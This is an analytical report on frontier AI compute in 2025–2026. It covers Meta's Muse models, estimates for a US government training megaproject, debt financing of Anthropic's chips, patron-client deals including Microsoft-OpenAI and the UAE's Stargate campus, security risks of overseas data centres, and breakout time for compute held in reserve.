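After rebuilding its AI division in 2025, Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 and Muse Wonder on 12 October. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the centre's computing power grew from 92,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 760,000 by late May 2026. The larger version of Muse Wonder scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. That was two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google at the time.

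Meta's spending did eventually produce a frontier model. Mark Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", implying that Llama 4 and Muse Spark were not. It came 18 months after Llama 4, and Meta's capital spending totaled $107 billion in 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 alone. A site with a gigawatt of total power typically costs about $30 billion, so training hardware accounts for only part of Meta's spending.

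Meta could not skip the trial runs by spending more money. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the model as "the next step on our scaling ladder", meaning that the company tests a recipe at one size before using it at the next. With Llama 4, Meta had gone ahead with a large run on a recipe that didn't work well enough. Meta was already using so many chips for AI by the end of 2025 that a shortage is unlikely to have caused the delay.

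Chips became the limit once Meta's Muse assistant grew popular. The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used it in its first six weeks. The assistant has not launched worldwide, and Zuckerberg told analysts that computing power was the biggest constraint, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result*.

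In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capital expenditures of $34.9 billion exceeded its operating cash flow of $32.8 billion. The company plans a new class of non-voting shares, partly to raise capital. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the squeeze on profit and cash flow to legal settlements as well as AI. The settlements explain the fall in profit, since operating income would have risen from $20.5 billion a year earlier to $22.9 billion without a $9.9 billion legal charge.

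### The estimate for an American "Manhattan Project"

A government could also try this route. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run such a project could carry out. They assumed that the government would pool private computing power and that investment would match the peak share of GDP spent on either the Manhattan Project (0.4%, or about $122 billion in today's economy) or the Apollo programme (0.8%, or about $244 billion).

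Their first calculation starts from the Apollo figure:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10^10 FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10^29 FLOP

The first 0.8 is the share of spending that goes on hardware. The bracket covers three years of purchases, with chip performance per dollar rising 30% a year. The next two terms convert dollars into peak computing speed, equal to that of about 17 million H100s. The last three terms are a 100-day run, 40% utilisation, and the doubling of speed from 8-bit arithmetic.

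The second calculation extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3×10^29 FLOP. With the utilisation and arithmetic of the first calculation, the same number of chips would give only about 1.9×10^29 FLOP. This is close to the headline estimate of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which would be 400 times the reference run.

The two results are similar, but they describe different projects. In the first, the government spends money on chips at today's prices, adjusted for progress. In the second, it takes control of chips that companies would have bought anyway. TSMC and the memory makers cannot expand quickly, so $244 billion a year of additional demand would mostly raise prices or delay other customers' orders. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out price effects. The second calculation avoids this problem only if the government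 can requisition or rent chips that companies are using to serve customers.

The power estimate looks too low. Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, or 274 watts each, including cooling. Colossus 2 needs about 850 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, and at that rate the whole project would need 23 GW. Epoch projects that Meta's Hyperion, which should have newer chips when it opens in 2028, would need about 440 watts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate the project would still need 12 GW. The estimate may be low because Berg and Ho include 40% utilisation among their assumptions about power. If they reduced electricity use in proportion, they reduced it too much, because a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power.

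This undermines the plan for supplying the project, which is to concentrate 8.8 GW of new gas plants, already due in 2027, near one site. Those plants would cover 7.4 GW but not 12 GW. The government could give its orders priority as national defence contracts under the Defense Production Act. But power plants of more than 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build, and xAI's order from abroad suggests that the equipment is already scarce. The project could instead divide the training run among several sites, which would ease the power problem but make networking somewhat harder.

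The schedule is tight for other reasons too. A 100-day run that ends on 31 December 2027 must begin by 22 September, so chips bought in the last months of the year would arrive too late. The team would also have to learn to train at hundreds of times the scale of any known run. Berg and Ho mention the need for trial runs as a caveat but do not allow time for them.

The most awkward caveat is a war over Taiwan, which is the event most likely to persuade Congress to pay for such a project but would also cut off most of the chips. A war might strengthen the case for pooling, since the United States would have to rely on the chips it already had. But it would rule out the growth in supply that both calculations depend on.

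Private investment in AI has passed the level of spending that Berg and Ho treat as a national emergency in their hypothetical project. AI data centres, hardware and networking amounted to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But companies divide the chips among many owners and uses, and Epoch AI also finds that a lot of AI computing power lies outside the leading laboratories. A government could contribute mainly by consolidating this computing power. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

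Nobody is close to having the required 27 million chips. The world had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, and Hyperion should have only about a seventh of that required number when it opens.

Public programmes are much smaller. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order that compares it to the Manhattan Project. The mission connects the Department of Energy's laboratories and supercomputers to speed up scientific research, but it does not pool private chips for a frontier run. The largest machine the department had announced by then, Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory, is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for the reference run but less than 1% of the project in the estimate. Epoch AI found that industry's share of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers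 rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

With 13 months left and no such project publicly under way, a run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 is no longer realistic. The method is still useful for other countries. By the first calculation, a state with a tenth of America's GDP, a little less than France's, could buy about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by spending 0.8% of its GDP each year for three years. The largest run in late 2027 may use 2.5 million. A rich, medium-sized country could therefore afford to get near the frontier with an effort on the scale of Apollo. It would still need suppliers willing to sell it the chips and people who knew how to use them.

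### Finance as a limit

Few developers can pay for a frontier cluster out of their own income. In 2025, Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and $9.7 billion in expenses, according to Epoch AI. It spent $4.1 billion on research computing, $2.9 billion on staff and $2.7 billion on inference. That November, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure.

Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic, about 11 times the company's 2025 revenue. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. A separate company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys the chips as they are delivered and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments service the debt, and if it stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold.

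The chip company Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, guarantees $30 billion of this debt, with a reported maximum loss of $29 billion. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion of the debt is not guaranteed and pays 8.5%. The 2.75-percentage-point difference overstates the value of the guarantee because the lenders without one are also repaid last.

The data centres have similar financing. Before the buildings existed, developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five sites with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the sites and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. Even with Google's support, the debt for the Lake Mariner site in New York State carries an interest rate of 7.75%.

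Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The study supports this conclusion for Anthropic, whose lenders committed much of the money before its revenue rose sharply in 2026, but is weaker evidence for other developers. Only 13% of the chip debt relied on Anthropic and the hardware alone, so the deal mainly shows that investors will lend when a large, profitable supplier backs the borrower. A newcomer without revenue or a guarantor would pay much higher interest, if it could borrow at all.

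The arrangement may also be hard to repeat at the size now under discussion. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use it for more than 20 GW of chips by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would cost about $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as in the first deal, it could lose almost $600 billion, less whatever its customers had already repaid. Lenders might well doubt that Broadcom could pay.

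Lenders are relying on revenue to keep growing. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised their annualised revenue from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that developers have to commit to computing capacity before they know what customers will want, and a developer that buys too much has to keep paying for it. The companies behind them also have less spare cash than before. Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital expenditures of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, as Meta's did. They can borrow or issue shares to cover the difference, but the pace of building would then depend on how much investors expect the chips to earn.

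A government can tax and borrow without promising investors a profit, so it could keep building after private lenders had lost confidence. It could even build more cheaply then, because a fall in private demand would free up chips, sites and engineers.

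## Programmes supported by a patron

Broadcom and Google made much of Anthropic's borrowing possible by promising to cover lenders' losses. Such support is common among frontier developers, with OpenAI and Anthropic training largely on other companies' hardware. Some Gulf states are now trying to get frontier-scale clusters in a similar way, with the United States as their patron.

### What patron and client exchange

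A patron firm usually provides capital and computing power together. The client spends much of the capital on the patron's computers, and in return gives the patron shares, part of its revenue or rights to its models. A patron state mainly provides permission, through export licences that let the client buy chips it could not otherwise get. The state may want investment and political loyalty in return.

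| Patron and client | What the patron gives | What it gets | How it keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Capital, cloud capacity | Shares, part of OpenAI's revenue, a licence to its models | Owns much of the hardware |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Capital, cloud capacity, Trainium chips | Shares, sales fees, long purchase commitments | Owns the hardware, invests in stages |
| Google and Anthropic | Capital, TPUs, guarantees | Shares, sales fees, long purchase commitments | Designs the chips, ties investment to targets |
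| United States and the UAE | Export licences | Investment in American data centres, a break with China | Licenses chips in batches, sets security conditions |

A patron that owns the hardware can decline to renew the contract, and one that delivers in stages can withhold later deliveries. Neither has much control over what the client already has, such as trained weights and experienced staff.

Patrons also learn from their clients. In January 2025, staff at the FTC, the American competition regulator, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. All three patrons build their own models, and the FTC staff found that the partnerships gave them sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the terms also included rights to consultation and control. Even without such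 rights, a cloud company can see how many chips a client uses and for how long, which is a good guide to the size of the client's training runs.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and has invested $13 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*. In return, OpenAI agreed early on to move some of its services exclusively to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. But it agreed not to pursue AGI without OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

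The exclusive rights were to last until OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI would declare when it had. This gave OpenAI a possible way out of the arrangement and gave its patron a reason to dispute any such declaration.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an agreement that loosened their partnership (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with others, and an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's stake was about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, it would have been 32.5%.

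Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs until 2032 and covers models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. But the two companies do not count model weights, architecture or the code for fine-tuning and inference as research, so Microsoft keeps its rights to those. Microsoft therefore has the models themselves, not just access to them, but to train a successor it would also need the research methods, to which its rights are weaker.

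If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, its models must also stay within set limits on training compute. Those limits are much higher than the compute used to train leading models in 2025, so they would affect only a very large training run.

Six months later, the companies ended most of the remaining exclusivity. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products appear there first unless Microsoft cannot or chooses not to support them. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, and the news site index.vn puts that share at 20%. According to Quartz (2026), these payments no longer depend on whether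 OpenAI has reached AGI, so the companies have less reason to argue over what the term means.

OpenAI had pressed for this freedom because it needed more computing than Microsoft supplied and wanted to sell to companies that use other clouds. It had turned to CoreWeave, Google and Oracle for computing in 2025. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn expanded an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud. The April terms removed the risk that Microsoft would sue over the Amazon deal, according to index.vn.

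OpenAI is still far from independent. It told investors in 2026 that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", though a spokesperson called this a standard disclosure that had been in place for years. OpenAI can now replace one supplier with another, at a price, but all of them own scarce chips.

Microsoft started well behind. MAI-1-preview, the first large language model it trained entirely in-house, came out in August 2025 and was trained on about 15,000 H100s, a tenth of the reference cluster. Microsoft had for years paid for frontier training without having to build a frontier team, and the new contract allows it to compete but does not provide the staff it needs to do so.

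### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Starting in 2023, Anthropic took money from two competing cloud companies and gave neither the exclusivity that Microsoft had. Its October 2026 stock-market filing shows how much it owes each of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested so far | About $18 billion | About $23 billion |
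| Further investment, with conditions | Up to $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110 billion through 2036 | $114.5 billion through 2033 |

Anthropic has to pay the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. It owes Amazon more than three times what Amazon has invested or promised, and it owes Google nearly three times what Google has. Critics have called these deals circular, because the same companies put money into Anthropic and then get it back as payments. The deals are much like a manufacturer lending a customer money to buy its machines, except that the patrons also get shares.

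The capacity Anthropic will get from Amazon is less certain than the amount it will pay. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years and secure "up to" 5 GW of capacity, with nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost about $220 billion to build, about twice Anthropic's minimum payment. Either Trainium capacity is much cheaper than usual or the minimum payment covers much less than 5 GW.

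Google's role extends beyond its own contract with Anthropic, because it also designs the chips that Anthropic gets through Broadcom. Broadcom will supply about 3.5 GW of this chip capacity from 2027, on top of 1 GW in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training and cloud provider, but has promised Google more money over a shorter period.

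Amazon and Google also sell Claude on Anthropic's behalf to customers who buy it through their existing cloud accounts, and they keep a fee. Sales through cloud companies, now including Microsoft, made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that the platforms kept about 16 cents of every dollar in 2025, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

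The fee seems to have risen since then. Anthropic's revenue for the half-year was $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so about $7.8 billion came through the cloud companies. Fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion over the same period. If nearly all of that went to the cloud companies, they kept about 35 cents of every dollar that came through them.

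Neither patron has much formal say in how Anthropic is run. After the company went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.7% of its shares and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Neither patron's shares carry votes. The founders have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust elects most of the board. Amazon's contract also limits its stake to 12% unless it waives the limit. Its stake falls to about 10.6%, within the limit, when stock options and similar claims are counted.

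Amazon and Google also have weaker rights to the models than Microsoft does. Amazon says its developers can build products with Claude, which means they have access to the model, but neither company has announced a licence to the weights like the one Microsoft has from OpenAI.

The patrons' influence comes from the hardware they supply. Anthropic's filing describes them as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors, and warns that conflicts of interest could affect its access to computing. Software tuned for Trainium or TPUs needs a lot of work to run well on other chips, and Anthropic concedes that moving to other providers would be costly and slow. Using several kinds of chip gives it some protection, because it can shift new work to whichever supplier treats it best.

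### The United Arab Emirates

The largest patron-supported programme led by a state is in Abu Dhabi, where the American and Emirati governments announced a 5 GW AI campus in May 2025. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster whose first 200 MW are due in 2026. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned.

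G42, the Emirati company in charge, is under the influence of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in exchange for access to American chips. In a similar deal in 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei's equipment.

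The first 200 MW would be enough for a training run at the 2025 frontier. If all of that power goes to IT equipment, it could run about 138,000 H100s, which would finish the reference run in 106 days. If it also has to cover cooling, the run would take about 138 days. Nvidia's GB200s would take 61 to 79 days. But even with GB200s, the full gigawatt would power the equivalent of 0.9 million to 1.2 million H100s, and in two years a frontier run could need 3.6 million.

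Construction is well advanced but apparently unfinished. An executive at Khazna, the G42 subsidiary building the site, said in August that two 100 MW buildings were enclosed and workers were installing equipment inside, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National still called the first phase's progress unclear.

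#### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026). Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that it would connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. This would give local customers access to models through inference. OpenAI could also train models there, but they would belong to OpenAI.

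American licences have followed the same pattern. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the two governments were discussing exports to the UAE of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In October, Bloomberg reported that the first licences covered American companies' projects but not G42, and that Washington had issued them only after the UAE made plans for matching investments in the United States.

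In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 is at least equal to a GB200, the full purchase would provide at least about 89,000 H100-equivalents, or three-fifths of the reference cluster. G42 could in principle do the reference run on these chips in about five and a half months if it put them in one place, used them for nothing else and stayed within the licence conditions.

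#### Whether the UAE gains training capacity

The UAE has money, power, some chips and people who have trained large models. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then the largest open-weight model available, which it had trained on chips rented from Amazon. By the 6 × N × D rule, the training took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the reference run.

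*Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) cites two other Emirati models, Jais and K2 Think, as signs that the country can compete. K2 Think is weak evidence, because its first version was built on Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That version came out four months after the UAE's agreement with Washington, so cutting AI ties with China evidently did not rule out using Chinese models.

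Emirati institutions are also buying more access. The state oil company ADNOC already has a 70-billion-parameter language model, developed with an Emirati partner, but on 2 November 2026 it announced that it would use an OpenAI platform to coordinate production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). Buying the platform makes sense for an oil company that wants the best tools, but it gives Emirati engineers no practice in training models.

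Spring Fu of Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence told Khaleej Times that "compute can be bought or built" but that people are the harder constraint. The government is training 80,000 of its employees to use AI agents, which may well improve public services. But a frontier programme needs a few hundred people who have run large training jobs, and they are more likely to get that experience from operating the cluster than from a course.

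So far the UAE mostly hosts training capacity that others control. Its position is closer to that of Germany, which has American nuclear bombs on its soil but no authority to use them, than to that of Israel, which came to own and run the reactor France helped it build. The main exception is the chips that G42 itself owns. If the UAE gets more chips of its own and its engineers learn to use them for large training runs, it could move from hosting capacity to building its own.

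### Saudi Arabia and the Chinese alternative

In May 2025, Saudi Arabia set up a national AI company, Humain, owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Humain intends to own and run data centres, train Arabic models and rent out capacity. Nvidia announced a first order of 18,000 GB300s, roughly a third of the reference cluster. In November 2025, Humain got the same authorisation as G42, for up to 35,000 chips, and agreed to develop a 500 MW data centre with xAI.

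Humain could be more independent than the Emirati project because it buys many of its chips for itself. But a large tenant such as xAI would take up much of that capacity, and Saudi Arabia has less experience of training large models than the UAE. Both projects depend on the same licensing office in Washington, and its authorisation to buy chips does not guarantee delivery, as the undelivered H200s for China show.

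China could in theory offer such states an alternative. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips, but had not reached a final deal. Huawei had also offered the Saudis and Thais remote use of a more advanced system in China. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but her ministry withdrew the statement within a day or so.

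Even if all 3,000 had been the better 910Cs, they would have amounted to about 2,300 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the reference cluster. China has too few accelerators even for its own developers. A state that breaks with Washington could get Chinese engineering help and download Chinese open-weight models, but it could not count on enough Chinese chips for a frontier run. The shortage weakens the argument that the United States has to sell its best chips to the Gulf before China does. That argument may become stronger towards the end of the decade if Huawei's output grows as planned.

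### Withdrawal, and clients that outgrow their patrons

A client that rents its chips can lose its training capacity as soon as a contract ends. If it owns the chips, it can keep using them after its patron stops deliveries, but they soon fall behind the frontier, and without newer chips the client loses its capacity to train frontier models.

Gulf governments have good reason to worry about this, because American export rules have changed several times since January 2025. What a Gulf state offers could also become less valuable to a later American president, as happened to Pakistan after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Emirati investment in American data centres gives some American companies an interest in preventing that.

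Contracts protect a firm better, but a patron may depend on someone else. Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips, and that if the financing fails, Anthropic's capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", as quoted in *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026).

Patrons face the opposite risk, that a client will stop needing them. Money was once the main thing Anthropic lacked. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its share offering and a private placement brought in about $105 billion more. Together, the holdings and the new money equal nearly 30 times the $8 billion cost of the reference cluster.

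Yet Anthropic has become more closely tied to its suppliers. Its computing commitments more than doubled during 2026, from over $417 billion to about $901 billion. Its cash would cover only about a quarter of that, though it could easily pay the $71 billion due in the first year. TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, and the companies with places in the queue for chips are mostly Anthropic's existing suppliers. A rich client can therefore still need its patron's chips long after it has stopped needing the patron's money.

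A developer supported by a patron can add others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for about $269 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 30%. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. The patrons have diversified too. Amazon invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft sells computing to both. No single supplier can now easily stop either developer, but several acting together could, for example under government orders.

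Corporate patrons can profit even when they lose control of a programme. On Anthropic's first day of trading, Amazon's stake was worth about $214 billion, roughly 12 times what Amazon had invested. A government that protects a programme gets no such return if the programme becomes independent, so it has more reason to withhold chips and keep its own companies in charge.

### Whether frontier data centres belong abroad

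The main argument for building in the Gulf is electricity. Projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 GW are waiting for grid connections in the United States, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. They are building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027.

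The UAE will need both. Its data centres used about 3 TWh of electricity in 2025, while 1 GW of data centres running continuously would use nearly 9 TWh a year. The full campus would raise the country's total electricity consumption by a quarter.

Construction of the Emirati site has so far been no faster than that of the best American ones. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 reached about 1 GW some 16 months after work began, while the UAE's first 200 MW were apparently not running 17 months after the announcement. If Khazna's executive is right that war caused no delays, it does not explain the difference. Cheap power saves little money, since electricity is a small part of the cost of a training run. The Gulf's advantage will be greater if local opposition and equipment shortages slow American construction over the next few years.

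Gulf investors also bring capital, which American developers can benefit from without building in the Gulf. But a government that pays for clusters in Texas will probably expect some in its own country too.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out four concerns about such sites: theft, foreign jurisdiction, dependency and physical attack. It leaves open how serious each risk is. The paper is the first from a project funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer.

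Spies or insiders could steal chips, software or weights. Restricting a foreign site to inference would still leave weights exposed, because the operator needs a copy there to answer requests. The operator could keep its newest model at home and serve an older one abroad, which would limit the damage but make the site less useful to the host. Where American staff run the cluster, they can count the chips, so a large theft would be hard to hide. The risk is greater where a local company runs the hardware and rents it to others.

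A host government may also have the legal power to demand data or change how a site operates, even if the site is American-owned. Encryption and American staff make it harder to use that power secretly, and the threat of losing future chips discourages the host from using it openly. That threat would weaken if American developers came to rely on a few large foreign clusters, because the host could then use their dependence as leverage in a dispute. Washington might also have to commit itself to defending the clusters. One gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is too small to create that dependence, but 5 GW, with several developers training there, might not be.

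The risk of physical attack is the most serious objection because attacks have already happened. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target in April. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war.

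Emirati officials have responded by redesigning the project. According to The Straits Times, the first phase will go ahead with added protection, while the rest will probably be spread across several sites in the country, some underground, with air defences and backup cooling. G42 says only that the work is progressing as planned and that it keeps the details under review.

The National warns that splitting clusters can reduce training performance. The loss need not be large over the short distances within the UAE if dedicated fibre links the sites. Separate grid connections, cooling and air defences are likely to be a larger expense. Dispersal also protects the hardware better than it protects a training run, since a strike on one site could interrupt training at all of them.

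A developer that regularly copies its weights to another country would lose chips and time in a missile attack but keep the model. A company with plenty of capacity elsewhere can tolerate that risk. OpenAI, for example, can treat Abu Dhabi as an addition to its American sites. The risk is harder for the UAE to accept, because its own programme would have most of its chips within missile range.

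## Capacity kept in reserve

A government that is not ready to pay for a frontier programme, but does not want to depend on foreign companies permanently, can hold some of the inputs in reserve. The value of a reserve is the time it saves if the government later decides to train a frontier model, so its main measure is breakout time, the time from that decision to a finished model.

### What an actor can hold, and how it ages

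| Held in reserve | Use in the meantime | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Answering users' requests | Fast: about four-fifths a year, measured against a frontier run |
| Power and sites | Ordinary data centres | Slow |
| A team | Training smaller models | Fast if it stops training |
| Chipmaking | Commercial production | Slow, with constant investment |

The figure for chips follows from frontier runs growing fivefold each year, so it does not apply to an actor that wants only a fixed level of capability.

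A site lasts longer than the chips in it. An owner who replaces H100s with GB200s gets about 75% more computing power from the same grid connection, but the newest racks need liquid cooling, which an older building may lack.

Researchers keep their skills current by using them, because methods change every few months. A team that trains only small models can keep up with new methods but gets no practice with the failures that appear when training on tens of thousands of chips. Chipmaking capacity takes the longest to acquire, and a factory that makes chips for cars cannot switch to making accelerators.

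### Breakout time

Breakout time is a sum of four stages:

breakout time = decision + freeing and rewiring the chips + training run + post-training

An actor with 30,000 H100-equivalents would need about 490 days for the reference run, compared with 100 days for one with 146,000.

Deciding to train a frontier model can take longer than training it. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, first suggested a frontier programme in July 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. The National Assembly passed the budget in December, and work should begin in February or March 2027. A company can decide in days, but this process should take about seven months, even in a rich country whose government wanted to go ahead.

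*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives rare figures on the computing used for post-training. The developers pretrained the model in 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, then spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning with roughly 10,500 GB300s. Reinforcement learning used more than twice as many chip-hours as pretraining.

The table adds up the stages for three hypothetical actors. Only the run lengths are calculated; the rest are assumptions, including the 90 days to convert an inference fleet, which is about as long as xAI took to install its second 100,000 chips.

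| Stage (days) | Company, 146,000 chips ready for training | State, 146,000 inference chips | State, 30,000 inference chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 10 | 220 | 220 |
| Freeing and rewiring | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Training run | 100 | 100 | 490 |
| Post-training | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 860 |
| Growth of frontier runs meanwhile | 2.3-fold | 8-fold | 44-fold |

The sum leaves out trial runs, so it applies only to a team with a tested recipe. Sixty days of post-training is also optimistic for the smallest reserve if reinforcement learning takes as large a share of the work as it did for Beam.

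A 490-day run is too long to be worthwhile, since the practical limit is about nine months. The state with 30,000 chips could instead train for 100 days and do about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the reference run. If efficiency has tripled each year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, that smaller run would now produce a model about as good as Grok 4. The team would have to know the newer methods, and it would still be well over a year behind.

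### Turning an inference fleet into a training cluster

An inference fleet often has the same chips as a training cluster, but its owner has connected and placed them differently.

Each copy of a model in an inference fleet runs on a few chips or a single rack and, unlike the copies in a training run, does not need to communicate with the others. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that the performance of a large training job depends largely on traffic among a cluster's accelerators, as distinct from traffic between the cluster and the outside world. An owner who expects only to serve customers can therefore save money by buying little network capacity between accelerators.

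Training and inference also strain a network differently. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) simulates groups of up to 36 H100-class chips and finds that extra connections speed up inference but not training if each chip's total bandwidth stays the same. Inference sends small messages, which are delayed by each hop and by congestion, while training sends large ones that need higher-bandwidth links. Thirty-six chips are very few, but *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) also describes inference as more sensitive to delay, and suggests network designs that give up some bandwidth to reduce delay. If manufacturers follow that advice, future inference fleets will be harder to convert to training than present ones.

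Training also needs far more memory than inference. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, covering the weight itself, its gradient and the running averages that guide updates, while inference can use just one. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs 16 terabytes for training and one for inference. Eight H200s can hold the model for inference, but training requires at least 114 working together, before counting intermediate results. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, finds that large training jobs on GPUs benefit from bigger groups of tightly linked chips. A fleet of eight-chip servers is therefore a poorer reserve than an equal fleet of 72-chip racks.

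Operators also spread inference fleets over many sites, and a large training run would need dedicated fibre between them. New cabling adds faults too. Even on a network Meta had built for training, switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 run, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026).

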